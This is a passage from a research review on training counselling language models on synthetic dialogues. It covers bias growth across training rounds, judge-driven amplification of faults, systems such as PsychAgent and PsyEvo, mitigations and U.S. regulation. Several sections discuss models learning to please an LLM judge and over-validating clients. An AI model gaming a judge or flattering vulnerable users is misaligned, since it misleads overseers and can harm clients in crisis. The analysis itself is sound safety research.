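In the first row, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 points while perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6. Lower perplexity is normally a sign of improvement, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the fall doesn't show that the model was getting better at writing about real people. The text may only have become more predictable.

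General ability also dropped, from 42.1% on MMLU at the start to 32.1%. Repeated training on nothing but biographies, rather than synthetic text, seems to have caused most of the loss. The human control scored 34.6% after four more rounds on human biographies, almost the same as the 33.8% after four rounds of seeded synthetic text. The gender gap, however, stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text and was larger than that after every round with synthetic text.

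The gap for the few-shot model that kept training rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to where it started. By that point, the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have happened because the model had become less accurate for everyone.

The individual figures are also noisy. In the continuing seeded runs, the model was 9 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses at the start and 43 points less accurate after five rounds. In the restarting runs, this difference was 8, 49 and 12 points in the last three rounds. A change of a few points in the overall gap between two rounds could easily be chance. The evidence for some increase is much stronger, since all 20 measurements with synthetic text were higher than all five with human text.

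The contrast with Roe and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. When training restarted each round, more than half of the increase came in the first round, and with seeded text the gap showed no clear upward trend after that. Similarly, with the photographs of activities, most of the exaggeration came from the first model. A single round of synthetic data may therefore be enough to strengthen a bias, even if later rounds add little.

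The studies also differ in ways that could affect the result. Proskurina and colleagues updated all of a very small model's parameters, while Roe and colleagues used LoRA on larger ones. Small models may be more prone to growing bias, since Roe and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles. A difference in how well a model recognises men and women is also harder to notice than a strange personality. The closest equivalent in counselling would be a model that adapted its help less and less well to certain groups of clients. The experiment on biographies shows that an average quality score could miss this, though not how quickly it would happen.

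### What selection does

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained on everything the model wrote. Developers of counselling models usually filter the dialogues or keep the best of several attempts, which can change how common a fault is before training begins.

Suppose a share *p*₀ of the dialogues contains a fault, and a judge keeps a faulty dialogue *r* times as often as a sound one. The odds of a fault, meaning the number of faulty dialogues for each sound one, are then *r* times as high among the dialogues that remain. If the next model reproduces those dialogues exactly and the same judge filters its output, the odds after *t* rounds are

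*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = *r*ᵗ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

The table uses invented values of *r* to illustrate what happens to a fault that starts in 5% of dialogues.

| How often the judge keeps faulty dialogues | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often as sound ones (*r* = 0.67) | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Equally often (*r* = 1) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Slightly more often (*r* = 1.1) | 5.5% | 7.8% | 12% |
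| One and a half times as often (*r* = 1.5) | 7.3% | 29% | 75% |

The fault can spread even if the judge's mistake stays the same size, because each round applies the same preference to data the judge has already shaped. The early increase would be hard to detect. At *r* = 1.5, the share rises from 5% to about 7% in the first round, and people who read 100 dialogues from each round wouldn't reliably notice the change.

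An *r* above 1 is plausible for some kinds of inappropriate advice, because some ratings reward specific, practical suggestions and LLM judges miss many of the faults that clinicians flag. The growth can still be slow. A filter that rejects 5% of faulty dialogues and 10% of sound ones has an *r* of about 1.06, which would raise the share of faulty dialogues from 5% to only 8.3% after ten rounds. A judge that rejects faulty dialogues more often than sound ones has an *r* below 1 and would make the fault rarer every round.

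Real training would be less tidy. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that imitation often loses some of a trait, so a judge's preference would have to be strong enough to offset that loss. *r* could also change once a fault became common. Adding data from outside the loop would slow the growth, as it does in Taori and Hashimoto's theory. If half of each training set came from a fixed source with a 5% fault rate and *r* were 1.5, the overall share would level off at about 9%.

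If developers have tested a judge on dialogues marked by clinicians, they can calculate *r* for each kind of fault before training. A judge could be stricter about medication advice than about over-validation.

### PsychAgent

Some counselling systems already select their own best sessions and train on them. In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on PsychEval, the synthetic dataset in which questions and suggestions make up nearly all the counsellor's turns. The model was then run in practice sessions with simulated clients.

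For each session, PsychAgent holds eight separate conversations with the same client. An LLM judge scores all eight for the counsellor's skill and the client's progress, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one. That conversation also becomes part of the client's history for the next session, and the model extracts techniques from it for a library of counselling skills. The judge's preference can therefore affect the model's parameters, its memory of the client and the techniques it can use.

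Choosing the best of eight sessions can make a fault much more or less common, depending on what the judge prefers. At one extreme, the judge always prefers a faulty session. If 5% of sessions have the fault, about 34% of the winning sessions would then have it, because that is the chance that at least one of the eight does. If the judge always preferred a sound session, a faulty one would win only if all eight were faulty, which would almost never happen.

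The method could also make a good but rare reply more common. If the model asks about suicidal thoughts in only 10% of the sessions where it should, a set of eight such sessions has a 57% chance of including at least one with the question. A judge that rewarded the question would make it far more common in the training data, while one that gave it no weight would leave it at about 10%. If none of the eight sessions included the question, even an excellent judge would have to choose one without it.

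Yang and colleagues tested PsychAgent with the same PsychEval protocol they had used for the reward. On the counselling measures shared by all types of therapy, it scored 7.32, compared with 5.88 for Qwen3-Max, the best of the general models. Removing the stage that trains on winning sessions lowered the score to 7.05. The test clients were different from the training clients, so the model hadn't memorised them, but a model that had learned to produce what this kind of judge scores highly would also get a higher score, whether or not its counselling had improved.

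Human ratings partly answer that objection. Two graduate students with psychology training rated 522 dialogues from three systems. Their average ratings were 4.30 and 4.37 out of 5 for PsychAgent, and 3.94 and 4.02 for Qwen3-Max. One of the four criteria was ethics, which covered unsafe guidance, professional boundaries and misleading diagnoses.

These results are encouraging for overall quality but are weak evidence about whether faults grew. The averages combine ethics with three other qualities and compare complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of training on chosen sessions. Raters were also instructed to give a default score of 3 when a dialogue offered little evidence, and not to penalise a counsellor for lacking a skill the situation didn't require. A set of sessions with few clients in crisis could therefore get good ratings without testing crisis care. Yang and colleagues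 leave stronger safety and privacy protections to future work.

The skill library gives some idea of what the model was learning. Of the 9,701 skills extracted from 715 dialogue records, the researchers judged that 5,923 added something practical to the closest existing technique. The most common additions included clearer steps, minimum actions, numerical thresholds, templates, ways to keep records, and rules for when to pause.

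One addition came from a client who was struggling to write. If their tension was at least 7 out of 10, the client would first bring it down to 3 or lower, then write for ten minutes. The client had already replaced audio recordings with cat emojis sent to a writing partner, so the counsellor offered the emojis as one way to keep a log. This fits the advice to the person well. But many of the additions make instructions more detailed, and a judge that rewards structure could favour them even when the client needs another question first. Yang and colleagues report that PsychAgent's largest gains were in planning and CBT technique, which fits this concern but doesn't show that its advice came too early.

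### PsyEvo

*PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counsellor that learns while in use, though so far only with simulated clients. It also uses Qwen3-32B, but the main model stays fixed. One part of the system learns which techniques suit each client, and a small LoRA adapter changes how the counsellor words its replies to all clients.

At each turn, the counsellor writes five possible replies. A copy of the same base model compares them in pairs on twelve criteria, and the system uses the results to choose the reply that the client sees. The comparisons also become training data for the adapter. After every five completed sessions across all clients, the system can update the adapter with a method similar to DPO if it has collected enough comparisons. One client's session can therefore affect the counsellor's replies to later clients.

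The system asks for each comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and keeps the preference only if the same reply is preferred both times. This is a good way to remove preferences that depend on which reply comes first. It can't remove a consistent preference for advice or agreement, which would appear in both orders.

In PsyEvo, as in Roe and colleagues' continual DPO, accepted updates carry forward to later sessions, but PsyEvo has some protection against drift. DPO measures how far a model has moved from a reference model. PsyEvo always uses the original model as that reference, while Roe and colleagues moved the reference forward each round. PsyEvo's current counsellor writes both the chosen and the rejected replies, so training doesn't automatically push it away from the original model, and the direction of change depends on what the judge prefers. Each update is also small,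 at most three training steps.

The test used 100 clients, each with 10 to 20 recorded sessions, so one run could in principle include hundreds of updates. The actual number may have been much lower, because each update needed 320 preferences from at least 32 sets of replies.

The part that learns about individual clients uses a different signal. After a session, it credits techniques according to the simulated client's emotional change, openness, cooperation and progress. These measures are sensible, but they could reward over-validation. A client with a delusion might open up more to a counsellor who agreed with it, which would make the system more likely to repeat the technique it had used.

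Yan and colleagues kept the evaluation more separate from the training than Yang and colleagues did. Gemini-3-Flash scored the finished sessions, and its scores never went back into the system. The feedback and the evaluation still partly overlapped, since both measured the client's mood and relationship with the counsellor. PsyEvo averaged 7.68 over three runs, compared with 7.51 when the researchers kept the adapter fixed. The gain was small but appeared in every run.

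For a separate check, three psychology experts rated sessions from 25 simulated cases without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Ethics (out of 5) | Overall (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PsyEvo | 4.53 | 4.10 |
| PsychAgent | 4.49 | 3.58 |
| CPsyCounX, an earlier counselling model | 4.49 | 2.95 |

The experts rated the three systems very differently on quality but almost the same on ethics. The systems may have been about equally safe, or the sessions may have contained too few difficult moments to separate them. Yan and colleagues describe the ratings as a small pilot with low agreement on individual dimensions. The experts also didn't rate a version of PsyEvo with learning switched off, so the results can't show whether its updates made unsafe advice more or less common. The researchers say that use under clinicians' supervision would require tests of crisis handling and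 policy drift, a gradual change in how the counsellor behaves.

If the judge reliably preferred sound replies, both systems could make inappropriate advice rarer faster than a developer could by rewriting dialogues by hand. The published ratings don't show whether *r* is above or below 1 for premature advice, over-validation or missed signs of suicide, and it may differ among the three.

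## Ways to reduce the risk

Developers could avoid many of these problems by training only on real counselling sessions, but few can get enough of them. Synthetic dialogues also shouldn't expose anyone's secrets, because the clients are invented, and developers can decide how often a rare situation appears. If one real session in 100 involved a client with suicidal thoughts, collecting 500 examples would take about 50,000 sessions, whereas a model could write 500 in a few hours.

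Human counselling has its own faults. In a test for *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals rated ten pairs of replies, each with one from a human therapist and one from GPT-5.2. They preferred GPT-5.2's replies on every measure. On a seven-point scale for avoiding counterproductive content, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 5.10 and the human replies 3.38. Ten pairs of single replies aren't enough to show who would run the better session, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human transcript is a model of good practice. Training on human text can also weaken a model's refusals more than training on synthetic text does.

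### Starting from real sessions

In *PsyDial*, Qiu and Lan (2025) tried to remove private details from 2,382 real text-based sessions from a Chinese counselling platform while keeping what was useful. Because most private details come from clients, the researchers blanked out all the clients' messages. Two expert counsellors changed names and ages in the counsellors' messages. The researchers then matched each client to similar posts from the PsyQA forum, and GPT-4o filled in the blanks using a post and the counsellor's messages as a guide.

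The invented client lines didn't always fit the counsellors' replies, so Qiu and Lan added a last step that rewrote the counsellors' messages too. This makes the final dataset less authentic than its method suggests. They fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on each version of the dataset and had GPT-4o score the model's replies in 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks.

| Training data | Overall score (out of 5) | Different words used by counsellors |
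|---|---|---|
| Original sessions | 3.38 | 25,100 |
| Client rewritten (three versions) | 3.20 to 3.22 | about 24,700 |
| Client and counsellor rewritten | 3.55 | 16,421 |

The final version scored highest, above even the textbook counsellors' own replies (3.42), but its counsellors used about a third fewer different words than the real ones. Repeated training causes this kind of narrowing, and here a single rewrite was enough to cause it. The higher score may be partly due to length. Qiu and Lan found that LLM judges favour longer replies, and counsellor messages averaged 31.1 characters in the final version, compared with 24.3 in the original sessions.

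PsyDial seems to retain some habits of real counsellors. Gong and colleagues labelled 14.8% of its counsellor turns as reflecting the client's feelings, and at most 4.1% of those in any fully synthetic dataset.

To test privacy, experts compared 500 of the final dialogues with the originals and found no private content carried over. That is a good result, but up to about 0.6% of the dialogues, or 14 of the 2,382, could still contain leaks. The method also needs real sessions, and it can keep a real counsellor's mistakes. If the matched forum post is milder than the original client's problem, a careful question about safety could follow a message that doesn't call for one.

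In *CPsyCoun*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model, GLM-4, to turn counsellors' case reports into conversations. They collected 4,700 anonymised reports from two Chinese platforms and kept 3,134 that each described one case completely. The reports explain the client's problem and what the counsellor did, but contain no dialogue. Acting as a supervisor, GLM-4 first turned each report into a note with a counselling plan. Then, acting as the counsellor, it wrote a conversation from the report and the note.

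The conversations therefore follow the course of real counselling, but a model wrote every line, and they average fewer than nine turns. Choosing complete reports may also favour cases that went well. To protect privacy, Zhang and colleagues removed identifying details with automatic rules, rewrote passages by hand and proofread the results. They share the reports only with people who sign a data protection agreement.

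Qiu and Lan compared models trained on CPsyCoun and PsyDial by having a licensed counsellor play a doctoral student who had worked on his thesis on Valentine's Day and argued with his girlfriend. By its fourth reply, the CPsyCoun model was advising him to shift his mindset and make time for her. The PsyDial model listened better, mostly reflecting his exhaustion back to him. But when he asked whether just getting the thesis done was the right approach, it called this his "primary task" without first asking what he thought. Data based on real counsellors may reduce premature advice without preventing over-validation.

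Role play between counsellors removes the need for real clients. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) builds on 6,589 hour-long Japanese sessions in which professional and trainee counsellors played both parts. After each session, the person playing the client rated it on 20 items, so developers can discard sessions with low ratings. But the sessions took more than 13,000 hours of participants' time, and a counsellor playing a client may be easier to help than a real client.

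### Planning the session

Developers who start with invented clients can still control the order of the conversation. For *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) took negative thoughts from PatternReframe, the collection used to build CACTUS, and split each into a problem the client would mention and an underlying automatic thought. An automatic thought is the quick, involuntary interpretation that CBT is used to identify and change.

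GPT-4o-mini wrote each session in two stages. First, the counsellor asked a fixed series of questions to find the client's automatic thought. The model then wrote a plan for changing that thought in five to seven steps. Before each counsellor turn, the model decided whether the current step had achieved its aim, and if it hadn't, the counsellor repeated the step. This process is aimed at premature advice, because there is no treatment plan until the questions are finished.

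The filter was also stricter than the CACTUS filter, which averaged several scores. GPT-4o rated each dialogue on the CTRS, and the researchers discarded any dialogue that scored 4 or below on any item. About a third of the dialogues failed, leaving 6,425.

The plan seems to help the trained model. In simulated sessions, the model with planning scored 5.00 out of 6 for guided discovery and 4.69 for strategy, compared with 4.14 and 3.15 without it. Three mental health professionals also rated 130 of the training dialogues, with averages between 4.83 and 4.96 out of 5 on six criteria. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell which dialogues were weaker, and none of the criteria covered safety in a crisis.

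As in CACTUS, the generator writes both speakers' lines and has access to the client's hidden thought from the start, so the questions may lead to it too neatly. A fixed order can also be too rigid for a client who needs something else.

*CounselTraj* (2026) uses a planner that learns typical sequences of questions, reflections and other moves from role play by human counsellors. The planner then produces a sequence for each short synthetic dialogue, and a model uses it as a loose guide to write a longer one. The resulting dataset has over 10,000 dialogues.

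### Including crises, refusals and ruptures

Even with a good plan, a model can't learn to handle situations that never occur in its training data. Developers can require the dialogues to include specific situations, such as a client who hints at suicide, one who asks the counsellor to set a medication dose, and one who says the last suggestion was useless. A good counsellor would ask the first client directly about suicide. She would decline to set the dose for the second client but help them contact the prescriber, and she would drop the failed suggestion and ask the third client what went wrong. The dataset also needs similar clients who aren't in danger, or the model might learn to raise suicide with everyone.

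Filtering training dialogues by outcome can undo the benefit of safety checks. *PsychēChat* (2026) describes a counselling system with a separate safety module that makes the counsellor redraft risky replies, which is a sensible precaution. But its developers kept only dialogues in which the client reached at least one goal and ended without negative emotion. This filter would discard a session in which a client in crisis agreed to call a helpline but still felt terrible, even if the counselling was excellent.

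Using several LLMs to generate the dialogues should add more variety than a longer list of client problems. In their single-pass dialogues, Gong and colleagues found that the choice of generator affected how the client's emotions changed far more than the topic or target length did. With GPT-4o, clients started out less distressed and improved about twice as much.

The evidence for deliberately including difficult cases is still indirect. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, replacing bad medical answers with good ones worked better than deleting them, which suggests that training on the right response helps. None of the counselling studies cited here compares the same model trained with and without crisis dialogues.

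### Directing clinicians to risky dialogues

Clinicians can review the dialogues where a mistake would do the most harm when the dataset is too large to read in full. These dialogues are easy to find in synthetic data, because a developer who asked the LLM for a suicidal client knows which dialogues contain one. If 500 of 10,000 dialogues involve a crisis and two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every one, the review takes about 170 hours of their time in total, compared with more than 3,300 for the whole dataset.

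For *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), six professionals independently scored 800 model replies to high-risk messages on five yes-or-no safety points. Such points need careful wording. A reply earns one of them by suggesting evidence-based ways to regulate emotions. In the study's example, an LLM judge awarded this point to a reply to someone who self-harms because it suggested tracking emotions, keeping a routine and finding healthy outlets for stress. This advice is reasonable, but a reply could earn the point without asking whether the person was safe.

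Another way to save time is to send clinicians only the cases where a judge model has low confidence. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a model evaluates simulated psychiatric consultations. When its confidence is low, clinicians choose between its alternative evaluations, and their choices become training data for the model. This should work well for close calls, but not for mistakes made with high confidence, such as those the CounselBench judges made about toxicity. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of the dialogues a judge has approved.

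### Preference data from experts

Experts can also teach a model directly, by choosing the better of two replies. For one pair, the DPO loss is

*L* = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*))]),

where *x* is the conversation, *y*₊ is the chosen reply, *y*₋ is the rejected one, π is the model being trained and π₀ is a fixed reference model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. Nothing else in the formula measures quality, so a wrong label trains the model towards the worse reply.

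Large datasets labelled by experts are rare. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs of replies, with GPT-4o's labels instead. Experts in social work and psychiatry wrote seven principles for a good reply, including avoiding harm, encouraging self-exploration and respecting how ready the client is to change. Twenty language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. The researchers averaged each reply's scores and kept pairs whose averages differed by at least one point.

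Two professional therapists checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, and one agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 184 and the other on 170. This is strong agreement, but the pairs were fairly easy to judge because the researchers had removed those with similar scores. Only about 2% of the client messages concerned crises, so a random sample of 200 would include about four such messages.

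As with the CACTUS filter, averaging the scores could hide a serious fault. A reply that scored 1 for avoiding harm and 5 for everything else would rank above a harmless one that scored 3 throughout. Developers could prevent this by rejecting any reply that fails on safety, whatever its average.

The best model trained with PsyCoPref beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, or 77% when the replies had to be similar in length. GPT-4o was the judge and used the same seven principles, so the result mainly shows that the model learned to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly. Its training also included a loop that can amplify a judge's bias. In each round, the model wrote eight replies to a message, and a reward model picked the best and worst for the next round of DPO.

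Other developers rely on the judgments of people who aren't clinicians. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses rankings by 335 people with experience of mental health problems, who know what helps them but may not notice a clinical risk. *LLUMI* (2026) builds 4,390 pairs largely from votes on Reddit comments. Votes are easy to collect in large numbers, but they reflect what forum users like, which may well include quick advice and agreement.

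Expert ratings may be most efficient when developers use them to test an LLM judge. *TherapyGym* (2026) includes 993 expert ratings of 116 dialogues for this purpose. Its developers then trained models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for CTRS skills and safety. The average CTRS score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 when experts rated the models and from 0.16 to 0.59 when LLM judges did. This close match is some of the best evidence that a model can get higher scores from a judge without just exploiting the judge's mistakes, though it concerns CBT skill and not crisis care.

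Jafari and colleagues warn that disagreement among experts matters a great deal if a small set of their labels can shape a model. Developers should therefore keep each clinician's label and the reason for it, rather than only an average.

### Keeping human data in every round

When a model trains on its own dialogues, human dialogues dilute whatever the judge favours. Suppose they make up a share *h* of every training set and contain faults at a rate *q*. The latest model writes the rest, and a judge keeps faulty dialogues *r* times as often as sound ones. If each model copies its training data exactly, a faulty share *p* in one round becomes

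*p*′ = *hq* + (1 − *h*) × *rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

in the next. As an illustration, let 1% of the human dialogues be faulty and *r* be 1.5. With half of each round's data from humans, the faulty share settles near 1.9%. Without any, a fault that began at 1% would reach 37% after ten rounds and keep growing.

| Human share of each round's data | Faulty share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
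| 10% | 70% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 1.2% |

The big drop between 25% and 50% occurs because the share of human data needed to stop faults from spreading lies between the two. While faults are rare, each round multiplies them by about (1 − *h*) × *r*, so they stay rare if this is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. With *r* at 1.5, human data must make up more than a third of the total to keep faults rare. In He and colleagues' tests on radiology reports, a quarter was enough for most of the improvement in perplexity, but with a judge this biased, faults would still spread at that share.

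For half its data to be human, a training set the size of CACTUS would need nearly 16,000 human dialogues. PsyDial's original sessions and KokoroChat together have about 9,000, in two languages. Most developers would have to use smaller datasets, reuse the same human dialogues each round or find a better judge. If the faulty share started at 1%, lowering *r* to 1 would keep it there with any amount of human data.

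Restarting training from the original model each round takes little effort, and it mostly stopped traits from growing in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments. It doesn't remove faults from the dialogues, so it can't replace human data or a good judge. Ending training with a small set of sound dialogues might also help, since correct examples quickly reversed misalignment in one of Wang and colleagues' models.

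### Recording who wrote what

Developers can keep a fixed share of human data only if they know which data are human, which is often unclear. In PsyDial, a person wrote the counsellor's original message, but the final dataset contains a rewritten one. PsyCoPref takes some client messages from MentalChat16K, which is partly synthetic. Zhang and colleagues tested their CPsyCoun model on 45 conversations from SmileChat, a dataset that ChatGPT wrote from forum posts.

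Datasets with different names can share a source. CACTUS, MAGneT and PSY-STEP all ultimately draw on the same collection of personas and negative thoughts, so combining them may add less variety than a developer expects.

A provenance record would show whether a person or a model wrote each message, which model and prompt were used, the original source, the round of data generation, any later edits and the judge's score. Saving this information takes almost no effort when developers create a dialogue, but recovering it later may be impossible. If the finished model has a fault, the record would help developers find the batch it came from, though it wouldn't show whether the advice was good.

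### Tests before release

The finished model needs its own test in conversations long enough for the client to object, change the subject or get worse. The real sessions used to build PsyDial averaged about 39 turns, so testing single replies covers very little of a typical session.

In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, researchers had a chatbot talk to artificial users, and clinical experts judged how well it delivered 14 components of behavioural activation, which treats depression by helping people plan rewarding activities. Only one component, explaining positive reinforcement, fell below the threshold. The experts also commented that the chatbot's instructions for tracking activities were vague and that it failed to check whether activities or rewards made therapeutic sense.

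The researchers proposed specific fixes, such as a fixed form for recording each activity and the person's mood before and after it. This is a major benefit of expert testing, because they couldn't have learned what to fix from an average score. But artificial users may be more cooperative than real ones, so a model that does well with them should still go through a supervised trial before release.

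### Limits on use

Mandal and colleagues say that nobody should use the MAGneT dataset or method to fine-tune a model for real clinical work. Experts usually preferred MAGneT's sessions for safety, but the researchers warn that a model trained on them could still give harmful replies, and that the invented clients may under-represent many groups. They want safety tests, bias audits, expert oversight and clinical trials before anyone considers real use.

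Other developers differ in how they say their work should be used. Qiu and Lan recommend using their models to assist human counsellors. Zhang and colleagues released the CPsyCoun dialogues for future research but did not make a similar statement about clinical use when describing the release.

Clinicians also seem to favour narrow uses. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, therapists rated model replies above other therapists' replies for clarity and support, but they were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. Such limits take little effort to state and could prevent serious harm, but stating them in a paper doesn't stop anyone from downloading the data.

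### What the law requires

In the United States, the strictest rules come from the states. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their laws differ considerably. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Maine prohibits AI therapy without a licensed professional, while Tennessee only stops companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

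Illinois allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada up to $15,000. But as Lopopolo explains in *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026), the Illinois law exempts apps sold purely as self-help. The same model could therefore be illegal if sold as a therapist but legal if sold as a self-help tool.

Some states regulate chatbots without banning them. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI and prohibits selling what users type. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to crisis services, and California has required crisis protocols since January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's governor vetoed a separate bill on AI psychotherapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). A guide on an app maker's website, *state laws on ai therapy and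 mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), found no federal statute.

In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), Moen counted 1,614 devices that use AI and are authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. None was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. An FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, but the agency had published no guidance on them by late September 2026. Many apps rely on the FDA's policy for general wellness products, which covers claims about managing stress but not claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

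These rules mostly govern what a product does, what its maker claims and how the company handles users' data. As these guides describe them, none sets a standard for the dialogues used to train a model. Utah's law comes closest. According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, it gives a company a legal defence if the company documents how it developed the model, involves a licensed therapist in development and review, and puts users' safety ahead of engagement. A company could presumably meet those conditions with an entirely synthetic dataset.

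### What developers disclose

Developers of mental health chatbots describe very different kinds of training data. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, reports that Therabot's developers fine-tuned two open models on expert-curated CBT transcripts, and that a generative version of Woebot used the company's earlier user conversations and common questions. DrBot's developers used 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts. TeaBot learned from only 240 examples of distorted thinking, which psychology students had taken from CBT literature. Two studies in the review relied on web-scraped and synthetic data.

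"Curated by experts" could mean that clinicians wrote the dialogues, corrected them or only selected them, and each of these gives a very different level of protection. In *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues at Google (2024) wrote that developers should be open about the limits of their training data, how they filtered it and which groups the model hasn't been shown to work for. A useful disclosure for a product trained on synthetic dialogues would also name the model that generated them and give the share of data that came from people, the number of crisis dialogues and how many of those a clinician had read.
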